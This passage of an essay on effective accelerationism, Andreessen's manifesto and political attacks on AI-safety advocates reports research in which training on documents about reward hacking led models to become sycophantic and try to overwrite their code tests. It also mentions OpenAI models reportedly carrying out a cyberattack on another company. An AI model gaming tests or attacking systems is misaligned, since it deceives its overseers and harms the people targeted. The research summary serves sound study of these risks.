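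Even so, Andreessen's open interest is a smaller epistemic fault than Verdon's hidden one was. Readers can discount Andreessen's claims because they can know about his interest, and rivals and journalists can remind those who overlook it. In other ways his interest is far more important, because the political spending involved is thousands of times larger than anything an anonymous start-up founder could have afforded, and it goes toward changing the law. That concern is more about democracy than about whom to believe. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) raises it about every large AI donor, including Anthropic.

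An AI company's warning of catastrophe is unusually good evidence only if it goes against the company's interests. In the example above, the investor calls AI dangerous 24% of the time if it is dangerous and 5% of the time if it is safe. The ratio is 4.8, slightly higher than the disinterested expert's 4. But an AI company may benefit from its warning. The New Atlantis reports a suspicion that the large labs want regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. A warning can also make the product look impressive, since only a very powerful technology could be that dangerous.

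Anthropic also spends money to promote its views. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, a network of super PACs that wants tighter rules than Leading the Future does. The company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of it went toward elections. In a New York congressional primary, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost. Anthropic's donations could come from sincere fear or from wanting rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't, and an outsider has no good way to tell which.

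A reader who knew only that OpenAI stood to profit from AI throughout this period couldn't have predicted whether its leaders would warn about the technology or pay to keep it lightly regulated. In May 2023 some of them signed a public statement on the "risk of extinction from AI". Brockman later became one of the biggest donors to Leading the Future, which favors light regulation, but then told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

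## Memes, irony and self-fulfilling belief

In July 2026 Verdon said on Manifold, physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that his message had always been to "accelerate or die". The slogan gives no reasons. People use it and other memes (jokes, images and phrases that others copy and pass on) for purposes that arguments serve poorly.

One of these is showing which side you are on. Ruby Justice Thelot, a design theorist quoted by Santiago Cortés, compares putting "e/acc" in a profile to putting your college there. It associates you with people who are doing something good and have "a common enemy". Accepting an argument doesn't do this, since you can agree with someone's reasoning and want nothing to do with them. Slogans also set a mood. Verdon wanted to make ashamed engineers feel like heroes, and an essay on economic growth probably wouldn't have cheered them up. Slogans are quick to write, too.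 Verdon told Hsu's co-interviewer that he could post a hundred tweets a day, which drew far more views than one careful post that took him a long time.

Verdon describes the spread of e/acc as contagion. In *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Fridman introduces e/acc as a "memetic optimism virus" (the transcript spells it "mimetic"), crediting the phrase to Jezos without saying where Jezos used it. That interview dates from December 2023, but Verdon was already using the idea in March, when he and Bayeslord debated Grimes in a Twitter Space. According to diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), an informal transcript with approximate wording, he said that without a viral countermovement people would have no immunity to the fear of AI catastrophe. He was calling his opponents' ideas a virus and proposing another virus as the vaccine. This is a frank description of his own philosophy, but an idea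 can spread like a virus without being true or helping the people who hold it.

### When a slogan becomes a claim

"Accelerate or die" is harder to classify than "Just do it", which nobody asks Nike to defend because it is neither true nor false. It is phrased as an order but includes a prediction about anyone who disobeys. A reasonable rule is that people should defend a slogan once they use it as a reason to act, or once they explain it in plain words and stand by the explanation. Verdon did both on Manifold. He said that anything that fails to maximize its speed of progress dies out, called this the reality of how life got here, and used it to argue against slowing AI down.

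Verdon's explanation contains several claims. When Hsu suggested that accelerators would outcompete everyone else, Verdon agreed that the others "just get faded out". This is a prediction about influence, and it could come true without anyone dying early. He also made a claim about genes, saying that builders earn money and status and so are more likely to pass on their genes and ideas, while a pessimist in a bunker drops out of the gene pool. Finally, he claimed that without better technology, the whole species will one day fail to stop an asteroid.

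The asteroid claim is plausible, but it gives us little reason to hurry this decade. The claim about genes looks wrong. Hsu joked that people who didn't want to accelerate could always join the Amish, but the Amish population doubles roughly every twenty years, much faster than the US population as a whole. Verdon could reply that the Amish are safe only because they live in a country with advanced technology and a powerful army. That's fair, but it changes the meaning of "die" to "depend on other people". Someone who hears only the slogan can agree with the most sensible-sounding version and feel that they have agreed with all of them.

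### How irony blocks criticism

Ironic posts are hard to criticize because the poster can decide afterwards whether they were making a claim. They can call the post a bold truth if readers like it, or say that anyone who objects missed the joke.

In the March 2023 debate, Grimes cited a recent tweet, apparently by Bayeslord. In her paraphrase, the future would be acceleration or Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Several people had sent it to her in a panic and called it insane. They seem to have read it as a threat, or as a forecast that machines would kill anyone who didn't support acceleration. Regular followers would probably have read it differently. Verdon argued in the same debate that big companies were using the fear of AI to get rules that would protect a monopoly, so to followers the tweet could mean that only fast, open competition would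 prevent a Skynet. Other readers would just have seen a joke about a film.

Bayeslord conceded to Grimes that she had a good point. He said newcomers take the words literally because they don't have the background to turn them into the "more accurate version". But he didn't say what that version was, and he neither defended the tweet nor withdrew it. He showed no sign of bad faith, but the criticism had no effect, because the claim that had frightened people apparently wasn't the one he had meant. He could have explained what he meant in a second tweet. Grimes suggested that the founders use new anonymous accounts for their jokes and treat everything they posted from their large accounts as a public statement.

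Verdon was less generous with other people's memes. In the same conversation he attacked the "shoggoth", a popular drawing of a language model as a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, wearing a smiley-face mask. He treated it as a statement that alignment is impossible and said that anyone who posted it had already given up. Grimes replied that its creator was incredibly optimistic. If readers should interpret the Skynet tweet in light of what its author believes, they should interpret the shoggoth the same way.

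Irony also caused problems for the founders. They repeatedly said they supported alignment work, but Grimes kept meeting people at parties who apologized at length before saying that someone ought to find out how these models work inside. These people had picked up the mood of the memes, and the founders' disclaimers either hadn't reached them or hadn't made much difference.

### Is it bullshit?

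In his essay *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt contrasts bullshitters with liars, who have to pay attention to the truth because they are trying to lead people away from it. Bullshitters don't care about the truth, and they hide this. One of his examples is a Fourth of July speaker who goes on about the divine guidance of the Founding Fathers. The speaker wants the audience to think of him as a patriot, and isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history. In many tweets about acceleration, the poster likewise mainly wants to come across as a certain kind of person.

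Whether the description fits the founders depends on how they choose their messages. In the debate with Grimes, Bayeslord distinguished between polishing a message you believe so that it spreads and searching all possible messages for the one that spreads best. He said that he and Verdon had only ever done the first. If so, Frankfurt's charge does not apply to them, because people who say what they believe are not indifferent to truth, even if they polish the message.

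Verdon said on Manifold that Twitter's algorithm pushed every debate toward two extremes, so he had to take the position furthest from the prevailing one, wherever his own opinions lay between safety and unfettered acceleration. He created Jezos as an "instrumental character" to do this. He seems to have believed in acceleration but chosen how extreme to sound for effect, and Frankfurt's account fits only that choice. Readers could infer from a Jezos tweet that its author wanted faster AI development, but not how much faster or how sure he was, since he would have posted the extreme version regardless.

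The late-night audio rooms where e/acc began resembled the "bull sessions" Frankfurt discusses, in which people try out opinions to hear how they sound, and everyone understands that nobody is committed to anything. He doesn't count this as bullshit, because nobody is pretending. Verdon has described his anonymous account similarly, telling Fridman that he started it to experiment with ideas. This works among friends, but it stops working when the same remarks reach tens of thousands of strangers who don't know that the speakers are only trying out opinions.

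### Keeping score on Twitter

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen blames the platform more than the people. In *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* (2021), he argues that Twitter makes conversation something like a game by awarding points in the form of likes, retweets and followers. The points measure popularity. A like from someone who laughed for a second counts as much as one from someone who learned something, and a reader whose mind slowly changes over the next year may add nothing to the score. People usually talk for many reasons, including to understand things and to be understood. But points are clear and pleasant to collect, and Nguyen thinks users gradually start to want them instead, a process he calls value capture.

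Verdon's description of Twitter agrees with Nguyen's. He said the algorithm rewarded violent disagreement as much as violent agreement, and he answered complaints about his style with "you can't argue against the results". But he also said he wanted attention because public opinion eventually shapes policy, so by his own account attention was still a means to a political goal. Nguyen's idea probably fits Verdon's followers better, since many of them had no political strategy and got a few likes for repeating a slogan.

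It fits the rest of e/acc's output badly, because nobody scores a three-hour conversation or a long statement of principles sentence by sentence. It also applies to everyone on Twitter, including people who warn about AI, so it is a reason to give anyone's tweets less weight than their longer work, but not to trust one camp less than the other. Verdon more or less invites readers to discount his tweets when he says he keeps his nuanced arguments for podcasts.

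### Do people who predict doom help to cause it?

Verdon has defended the idea of hyperstition at length on podcasts. The word comes from Nick Land's circle and combines "hyper" with "superstition". It means an idea that becomes true partly because people believe and spread it. Sociologists have studied something similar since Robert Merton wrote about the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, a false rumor that a bank is about to fail leads customers to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Optimism can work this way too. Verdon told Hsu that he had to be a "slightly insane optimist" to try to redesign the computer chip from scratch, and that otherwise the technology might not have existed for another 20 years.

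He thinks fear works the same way. He said that people who are obsessed with AI doom make it more likely, and that they could reduce the danger by not thinking about it, just as a car goes where the driver is looking. His example was people who worry so much about terrible viruses that they start exploring how to make them, until one leaks from a lab. He also said that an AI company preoccupied with cyberattacks had trained its model to be good at them.

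Some history supports Verdon's view. In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known person warning of AI catastrophe, had done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject and had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding. Verdon's explanation is that vivid stories about human-level AI gave the heads of AI companies a product to aim for and gifted believers to hire.

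But this shows only that the prophets of doom sped up AI. That made a catastrophe more likely only if building AI faster is dangerous, which they believe and Verdon denies. He even credits them with the current boom. He could reply that he fears a different catastrophe, in which frightened people demand central control and a government or company ends up controlling a single all-powerful AI. That reply is consistent, but a prediction of one disaster that causes a different one is not a self-fulfilling prophecy.

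Fears can also prevent what people are afraid of. Programmers in the 1990s feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, so they spent years fixing them, and very little went wrong. Verdon himself imagined a water bottle on the edge of a table and said that an anxious person would want to do something about the uncertainty. Presumably they would move the bottle, making it less likely to fall. Whether the fear of AI is more like the bottle or the bank depends on what frightened people do, and Verdon gave no way of telling. Without one, his argument could be used against any warning, including a correct warning that a bridge was about to collapse.

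It could also be used against e/acc. Grimes told the founders that by talking about a train nobody could stop, they were scaring people into demanding the regulation e/acc wanted to avoid. She said she had recently begged a powerful lobbyist not to push for regulation because of things the founders had said.

### Experiments on training text

The claim about hyperstition also has a technical version, which doesn't depend on human psychology. Verdon compares the brain to a language model, but his argument is about what people do. Language models learn from text, some of which describes how AI systems behave. A model trained on many stories in which AIs betray their makers might behave the same way when told that it is an AI. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this worry in a 2025 essay, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*.

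Researchers at Anthropic had tested a narrow form of it that January, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. The researchers generated one set of documents describing Anthropic's model Claude as often reward hacking, and another describing it as never doing so. Neither set showed how to do it. After further training on the first set, models became more sycophantic, and some occasionally tried to overwrite the tests meant to check their code. Standard post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, removed the most serious behavior.

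*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice and colleagues, 2026) went further by varying the training text from the start. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text, then had them choose between good and bad actions for an AI. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs raised that rate, but adding documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, lowering it to 9%. Post-training shrank these differences but didn't eliminate them.

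So the technical version has real evidence behind it, and people who write about AI should take it seriously. It doesn't support Verdon's advice, though. The models were small by current standards, and picking an answer from a list is a long way from running a company's computers. The researchers also wrote the extra documents for the purpose and supplied them in bulk. Nobody can tell from this how much essays by worried researchers affect a commercial model, compared with newspapers or a century of science fiction. (Verdon's favorite films include *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer murders most of the crew.)

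The results also suggest a better remedy than silence, which is for AI companies to change what their models are trained on. They can filter out some of the frightening text or add stories in which an AI could do something terrible but doesn't. People who have thought hard about what could go wrong will write better stories of this kind than people who have followed Verdon's advice to stop thinking about it.

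### In defense of the memes

Asparouhova's essay in The New Atlantis defends e/acc's effect on morale. She draws on the scholar Carlota Perez to argue that technologists have usually championed new inventions while outsiders worried about them. With AI, many of the people building it became alarmed before it had done any demonstrable harm. She traces this loss of nerve to the public backlash against technology companies in the 2010s, especially after the 2016 election. She sees e/acc more as a "cultural mirror" for people who were tired of feeling guilty than as a program. She admits that its followers can be juvenile and let their love of memes overshadow the substance, but she thinks the change of mood was long overdue. If she is right, "accelerate or die" may be better understood as encouragement than as a factual claim to be checked.

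Asparouhova is probably right that it cheered people up. Verdon told Hsu's co-interviewer that he often hears from people who used to be depressed about AI, and that some of them went on to start companies. Those messages are a biased sample, since people the memes frightened are unlikely to write to thank him, but there is no reason to doubt that he gets them. Cheering people up is worth something whether or not AI is dangerous. But Asparouhova also thinks that AI developers were too gloomy about AI in particular. Whether they were depends on how dangerous AI is, since their gloom may have been a response to real evidence of danger.

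Movements of every kind use slogans. In 1987 activists in New York began putting up posters that read "Silence = Death", and the slogan didn't discredit what they said about AIDS. Some of the activists who adopted it learned enough about drug trials to argue with the scientists running them. People who fear AI use blunt slogans too. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is at least as alarming as "accelerate or die". They argue for that claim in the book, so readers can judge whether the argument works. Verdon also argues for his slogan, mostly from thermodynamics, and critics who quote only the slogan haven't answered his argument.

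## Naming opponents as enemies

The thirteenth section of the manifesto, "The Enemy", opens with "We have enemies." Andreessen then adds, "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas." He says society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life for six decades, under twelve names. The first is "existential risk", and the others include "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety", the internet companies' term for departments that deal with fraud and abuse. VentureBeat called publishing an explicit enemies list "a marked escalation".

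If the enemies Andreessen names really are ideas, he is expressing ordinary disagreement in strong language, but if they are people, he is also telling readers whom to ignore.

### Are the enemies people or ideas?

Many entries on the list fit his description. Stagnation, central planning and monopoly aren't people, and anyone can oppose them without insulting anybody. But he also lists "the know-it-all credentialed expert worldview" and calls it "delusional, unelected, and unaccountable". The words "unelected" and "unaccountable" only make sense if he means the experts who hold that worldview. He describes institutions as "frantically trying to justify their ongoing funding", which is a claim about the motives of the people who run them. He also says that "our elites" wish for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death". Someone who wanted more suffering and death would be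 a bad person by almost any standard, and people who want to slow AI down usually say they are trying to prevent deaths.

Andreessen's longest entry is a passage from Nietzsche about the Last Man, a comfortable creature who risks nothing and is "ineradicable as the flea". In Nietzsche's book, the crowd hears this description and asks to become Last Men, so it is as much a general warning as an insult. Andreessen uses it partly as a warning, since he follows it with "We aspire to be… not that."

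He then describes his opponents as people "captured" by "zombie ideas". He says they suffer from ressentiment, Nietzsche's term for the bitterness of people who can't strike back at the strong and come to call strength evil. He writes that techno-optimists must help them out of their "self-imposed labyrinth of pain".

The distinction survives in one sense, because Andreessen thinks captured people are unwell, not wicked, and invites them to join him. But a reader deciding whether to listen to someone has little reason to care whether that person is unwell or wicked. The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that once we see a person's opinions purely as symptoms, we may treat, manage or even talk to that person, but we can't reason with them.

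### What each accusation needs

Andreessen opposes certain ideas, labels the people who hold them, alleges that these people coordinate, and attributes their beliefs to their psychology. Each of these needs different evidence.

To oppose an idea, he needs only reasons against it. He could be right that the Precautionary Principle (roughly, that people should hold back a new technology until they know it is safe) has done great harm, no matter who believes in it or why.

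Anyone who labels an opponent needs to know that the person holds the view the label describes. The usual accelerationist labels are "doomer" and "decel". Neither appears in the manifesto, but Gordon (2023) reported in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* that Andreessen attacked "doomers" in an essay that June. A doomer expects a catastrophe, while a decel wants AI to develop more slowly. Someone who worries only about jobs may want slower AI, and someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely may still want their own country to build AI first. People use both words far too broadly. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and wants safety tests gets the same label as one who is sure everyone will die. Some people cheerfully call themselves doomers, but people are less likely to adopt "decel" because it rhymes with "incel".

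Historians can say that tobacco companies ran a campaign to make people doubt that smoking causes cancer, because they have the companies' internal memos. Andreessen offers no comparable evidence of a coordinated campaign against technology, and the twelve names he lists for it have no obvious common source. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought "existential risk" into use in a 2002 paper, the United Nations adopted the Sustainable Development Goals in 2015, and banks were managing risk long before either. Perhaps Andreessen only means that educated people have been gloomy about technology since the 1960s. That is plausible, but sharing that mood doesn't make anyone part of an organized campaign.

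Psychological explanations are the easiest to invent. C. S. Lewis made up a character, Ezekiel Bulver, who as a child heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answered, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Lewis argued that you have to show that a belief is wrong before it is worth explaining why anyone holds it. The explanation then needs evidence about the people concerned.

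If ressentiment explained the fear of AI catastrophe, we would expect to find it mainly among people whom the technology industry had left behind. But Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, has that fear, and so do the heads of some leading AI companies. Andreessen may have been thinking of other people, such as opponents of economic growth, but he put "existential risk" at the top of his list. An unfriendly critic could just as easily attribute e/acc to ressentiment without reading Verdon's arguments, since Asparouhova presents the movement as a mirror for technologists who were tired of feeling guilty.

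### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen had made a much better claim about motives four months earlier in "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023), where he divided the people calling for restrictions on AI into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". The terms come from the economist Bruce Yandle, who pointed out in 1983 that laws closing liquor stores on Sundays pleased both Baptists, who wanted people to drink less, and bootleggers, who could sell more when the legal shops were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the law, and the bootleggers profited from it without the two groups ever having to meet.

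In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. The Bootleggers are executives who would profit from rules that keep out start-ups and free, open-source models. SiliconANGLE (2023) described the two groups as the missionaries of a "moral panic" and the people who take advantage of it.

This theory doesn't require a conspiracy, and it can be checked. Bootleggers should discover the danger at about the time they have something to sell, favor rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves, and lose interest in rules that would seriously hurt them. OpenAI's record is mixed. In February 2015, months before the company existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, which is earlier than the theory predicts. In May 2023 he suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the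 most powerful models, as the theory predicts. But a company counting on regulation to protect it would hardly want its president to fund Leading the Future, as Brockman did. Anthropic's spending in favor of rules fits the theory better, though it also fits sincere fear.

Andreessen also mentions a cynic's view that anyone who earns a salary or a grant by spreading panic about AI is probably a Bootlegger too. This claim is nearly impossible to refute, because every full-time critic needs an income.

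To his credit, he says in the essay that impugning people's motives isn't enough and that both groups' arguments deserve consideration on their merits. He then takes up the supposed risks one at a time, beginning with "Will AI kill us all?" He left this step out of the manifesto.

### Does the manifesto create an echo chamber?

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. People in a bubble don't hear from outsiders, perhaps only by accident, while people in an echo chamber may hear from outsiders all the time but have already learned not to trust them.

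In an echo chamber, someone the members trust tells them that outsiders are corrupt, malicious or deluded. Suppose an outsider warns that AI will cause a disaster, but the members believe fear would lead that person to give the warning 90% of the time whether AI were dangerous or safe. The likelihood ratio is 90/90, or 1, so the warning doesn't change their minds. If the trusted person also predicted that outsiders would attack, each attack makes that person look more reliable. Members can reason sensibly at every step and still move further from the truth. For this reason, Nguyen thinks new evidence can break an epistemic bubble but may reinforce an echo chamber.

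It is sometimes right to warn people about a source in advance, as when doctors tell patients to distrust people who sell miracle cures. But the warning should rest on evidence and be narrow enough that it doesn't apply to honest critics.

Andreessen's warning is very broad. His manifesto begins, "We are being lied to." By the end of the section called "The Enemy", a reader who believes him has a reason to discount a professor as delusional, a regulator as protecting a budget, a safety team as part of the campaign, and a worried friend as captured, before hearing what any of them thinks about AI. Instead of notes, he lists his patron saints and promises that those who read them "will become a Techno-Optimist".

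Andreessen also promises to "explain to people captured by these zombie ideas that their fears are unwarranted". Outsiders could examine a real explanation and reply to it, which is the opposite of what happens in an echo chamber. But he has already decided that the fears are unwarranted, and he doesn't offer to listen. His next sentence, where a reader might have expected the explanation to begin, is the diagnosis of ressentiment. He would presumably see someone who heard him out and still disagreed as even more captured.

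Other parts of the manifesto fit badly with an echo chamber. Andreessen praises free discourse and says he would rather have unanswerable questions than "answers that can't be questioned". Anyone who read the work of the people on his list of saints would also come across existential risk fairly quickly. One of them, Bertrand Russell, asked in a 1955 public statement, which Albert Einstein had also signed, whether humanity would put an end to itself with nuclear weapons. Another, John von Neumann, published an essay the same year called "Can We Survive Technology?"

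An echo chamber is a community rather than a single document, so whether the manifesto has produced one depends on how its readers behave. Verdon debated Leahy, and he and Bayeslord talked at length with Grimes, something they wouldn't have bothered to do if they had stopped listening to outsiders. According to a16z, Andreessen and Horowitz also answered listeners' questions about the manifesto, though only in a conversation with each other. The manifesto gives readers the distrust that an echo chamber needs, but there is no good evidence that it has made them stop listening to outsiders.

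### The same accusations in Washington

By 2025 people in the Trump administration were making similar accusations. That October Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, applied the bootlegger theory to Anthropic, writing on X that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of "defective altruism" and said its "true objective" was to seize a veto over military operations. He was replying to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum copied his reply into a thread called *Department of War*. Hegseth had a real complaint, since a supplier's terms can limit what an army does, but he gave no evidence that this was the secret purpose of Anthropic's terms.

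On Saturday 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking for slower AI development. The following Monday Trump posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). In another post that day, quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". Amodei had instead written that he was worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet.

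A hoax requires someone who knows the story is false, and Trump offered no evidence that the people warning about AI don't believe what they say. One of his arguments even suggests that they do. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He seems to have meant that they were bad at business. But if the rules would ruin them, they can't be "bootleggers" who support regulation for profit, and sincere fear becomes a likelier explanation.

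Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Sacks and his co-hosts of the podcast "All-In" also suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI.

Sacks is right about the funding. In an essay hostile to effective altruism, Compact counted $1.25 billion from six aligned grantmakers in 2025, though effective altruists also fund work on malaria and farm animals. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, adds that one such organization, Open Philanthropy, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Money like this helps people who agree with each other find jobs and publish. But to show that the September warnings were a psyop, Sacks would need evidence that somebody planned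 them, and their timing has a more ordinary explanation. In July, OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, and Amodei gave this as one of his reasons for writing.

By 15 September, the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on its @DoWCTO account. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

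The next week a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump began circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO as face of AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes the memo as claiming that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families". The memo names Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people behind the movement. Both have said they aren't effective altruists, although Scribner notes that Time found deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders. An internal memo is the kind of evidence that would support a charge of coordination, and this one supports a charge against Sacks's own side.

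Trump softened within days. *Trump floats 'AI Force' to boost industry* (Graham, 2026) quotes a post in which Trump promised to cherish AI and help it grow, then added that "we will also be looking for BAD". In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. The memo circulated in the same week as the "AI Force" post, so his allies didn't soften toward effective altruists as quickly.

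The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured the public. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Few of them can be effective altruists, though the poll doesn't show whether they are right.

There is no direct evidence that this language came from e/acc or the manifesto. Trump has been calling things hoaxes for a decade, as Basu points out, and he grouped AI risk with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Hegseth was in a dispute with a supplier. The best-documented channel from Silicon Valley to the government is Sacks and his podcast. On the day of the "hoax" posts, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took a call from Trump on stage at the podcast's annual summit. Andreessen may have had some influence through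 the president's science council. Showing that his language shaped the government's would require a draft, a witness or at least a distinctive phrase that both used, and no official seems to have adopted his term "ressentiment".

### A call to arms

Defenders of the manifesto can say that it is a call to arms, which nobody reads for a fair summary of the other side. a16z presents it as a challenge to "the prevailing pessimistic narrative around technology". This excuses the tone and the lack of qualifications, but not an unsupported factual claim about a six-decade campaign. Writers of manifestos can also answer their opponents. Marx and Engels spent much of the second chapter of the *Communist Manifesto* replying, rudely, to objections to communism.

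Defenders can also rightly say that the other side does the same. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, uses the word "cult" for a set of beliefs that includes a moral duty to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible, which describes much of e/acc. Torres, who attacks both e/acc and effective altruism, calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), but explains the reasons in enough detail for readers to judge them.

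Writing from the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) also makes a claim about motives, arguing in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that the Silicon Valley elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Gyauch-Lewis accuses effective altruists of providing excuses for the AI industry's owners, whereas Trump's allies accuse them of holding the industry back. Neither accusation is much use without evidence of what particular people wanted.

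The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch effective altruism, did something similar in its defense. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), he attributes the attacks to the critics' ignorance and suggests that an unpopular administration has targeted a popular movement. But he also answers the line about shrimp and families with figures readers can look up. Donors have sent $1.4 billion to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, which expects the money to save more than 340,000 lives.

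## Assertion and argument in the manifesto

Andreessen, unlike Singer, gave very few figures that readers could check, and reviewers noticed right away. Roberts (2023), an editor at Fortune, found the manifesto more notable for its style than its substance. Three days later, Fortune (2023) likened Andreessen's optimism to "blind faith" that leaves no room for doubt or debate.

The manifesto has 107 sentences that begin with "We believe", 26 of them in the section called "Technological Values". Thirty-two of the 107 begin with "We believe in", and most of these profess a value, such as adventure, merit or bravery. Those sentences don't need evidence. But Andreessen also uses "We believe" to introduce factual claims, such as the claim that technology drives wages up. That claim could be false, but a reader who disputes it can feel rude, as if they were attacking his values.

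Andreessen does give some arguments, more than his critics suggest. He argues that only technology can sustain growth, and that technology must also raise wages. His reasoning on wages is that a market pays workers according to their marginal productivity, the value that one more worker adds, and that technology raises productivity. He adds that 300 years of history prove it.

But technology can raise the average output of workers while lowering what an extra worker adds. A fully automated warehouse with a single guard produces an enormous amount per worker, but hiring a second guard would add almost nothing. Wages have also followed productivity less closely than Andreessen says. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages caught up later, so Andreessen is right about the long run,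 but some people worked their whole lives without seeing much of the benefit.

### His own standards

In the manifesto, Andreessen says he believes in "the actual Scientific Method" and praises "testing ideas empirically". He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, whom he lists as a patron saint, on the ignorance of experts. In 1974, Feynman told Caltech's graduating class that scientists should report everything they know that might make their results wrong. Andreessen comes close to doing this only once, when he admits that machines take some choices away from people, and he says in the same sentence that other freedoms more than make up for it.

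The claim that "there is no material problem" that more technology can't solve is hard to test, because a believer can say that any unsolved problem needs more technology. Andreessen supports the claim with a list of successes, including electric light, indoor heating and vaccines. He also writes that we had a problem of isolation, "so we invented the Internet", but five months earlier the US Surgeon General had published a report treating isolation as still a problem, *Our Epidemic of Loneliness and Isolation*.

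He offers his list of patron saints "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". The names are some help, since Julian Simon and Joel Mokyr wrote at length about population and technology. But a reader who doubts a particular sentence has 56 names to search and isn't told which book to check. Because he also believes in challenging the authority of experts, it is odd that he asks readers to accept a list of names in place of citations.

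### Three claims checked

Andreessen writes that the economist William Nordhaus "has shown" that people who create a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value. He reports the figure correctly. In a 2004 study of the American economy from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value, because competitors copied them and prices fell. The estimate depends on a model, so "has shown" is a bit strong.

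Andreessen then concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio", and ends with "QED". This doesn't follow, because Nordhaus worked from productivity and profits, which leave out most harm to people who neither make nor buy the product. Leaded gasoline gave drivers a cheap way to stop their engines knocking, and its makers probably kept only a small part of that benefit, but it also poisoned children. We can't tell from an average across a whole economy whether a particular technology does more good than harm, which is what people disagree about with AI.

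He is also right, narrowly, that Americans emit less carbon per person than they did a century ago. They emitted roughly 14 or 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide each from fossil fuels in 2023, compared with 16 or 17 in 1923. The comparison would have been less certain with 1921 or 1922, when a slump and then a coal strike reduced coal use. Still, it is impressive that Americans are now about six times richer without emitting more per person.

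The statistic covers only emissions per person, though. The US population has tripled since 1923, so the country's total emissions have more than doubled, and the climate responds to the total. Andreessen also says emissions fell "even without nuclear power", but nuclear plants supply nearly a fifth of American electricity. If power companies had burned coal or gas instead, emissions per person would be one or two tonnes higher, which is about as much as they have fallen since 1923.

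Andreessen is wrong to claim that, in a properly free market, David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". The theory, from 1817, explains why two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Ricardo used it to explain what countries should produce. It assumes that people have work, so it can't guarantee employment.

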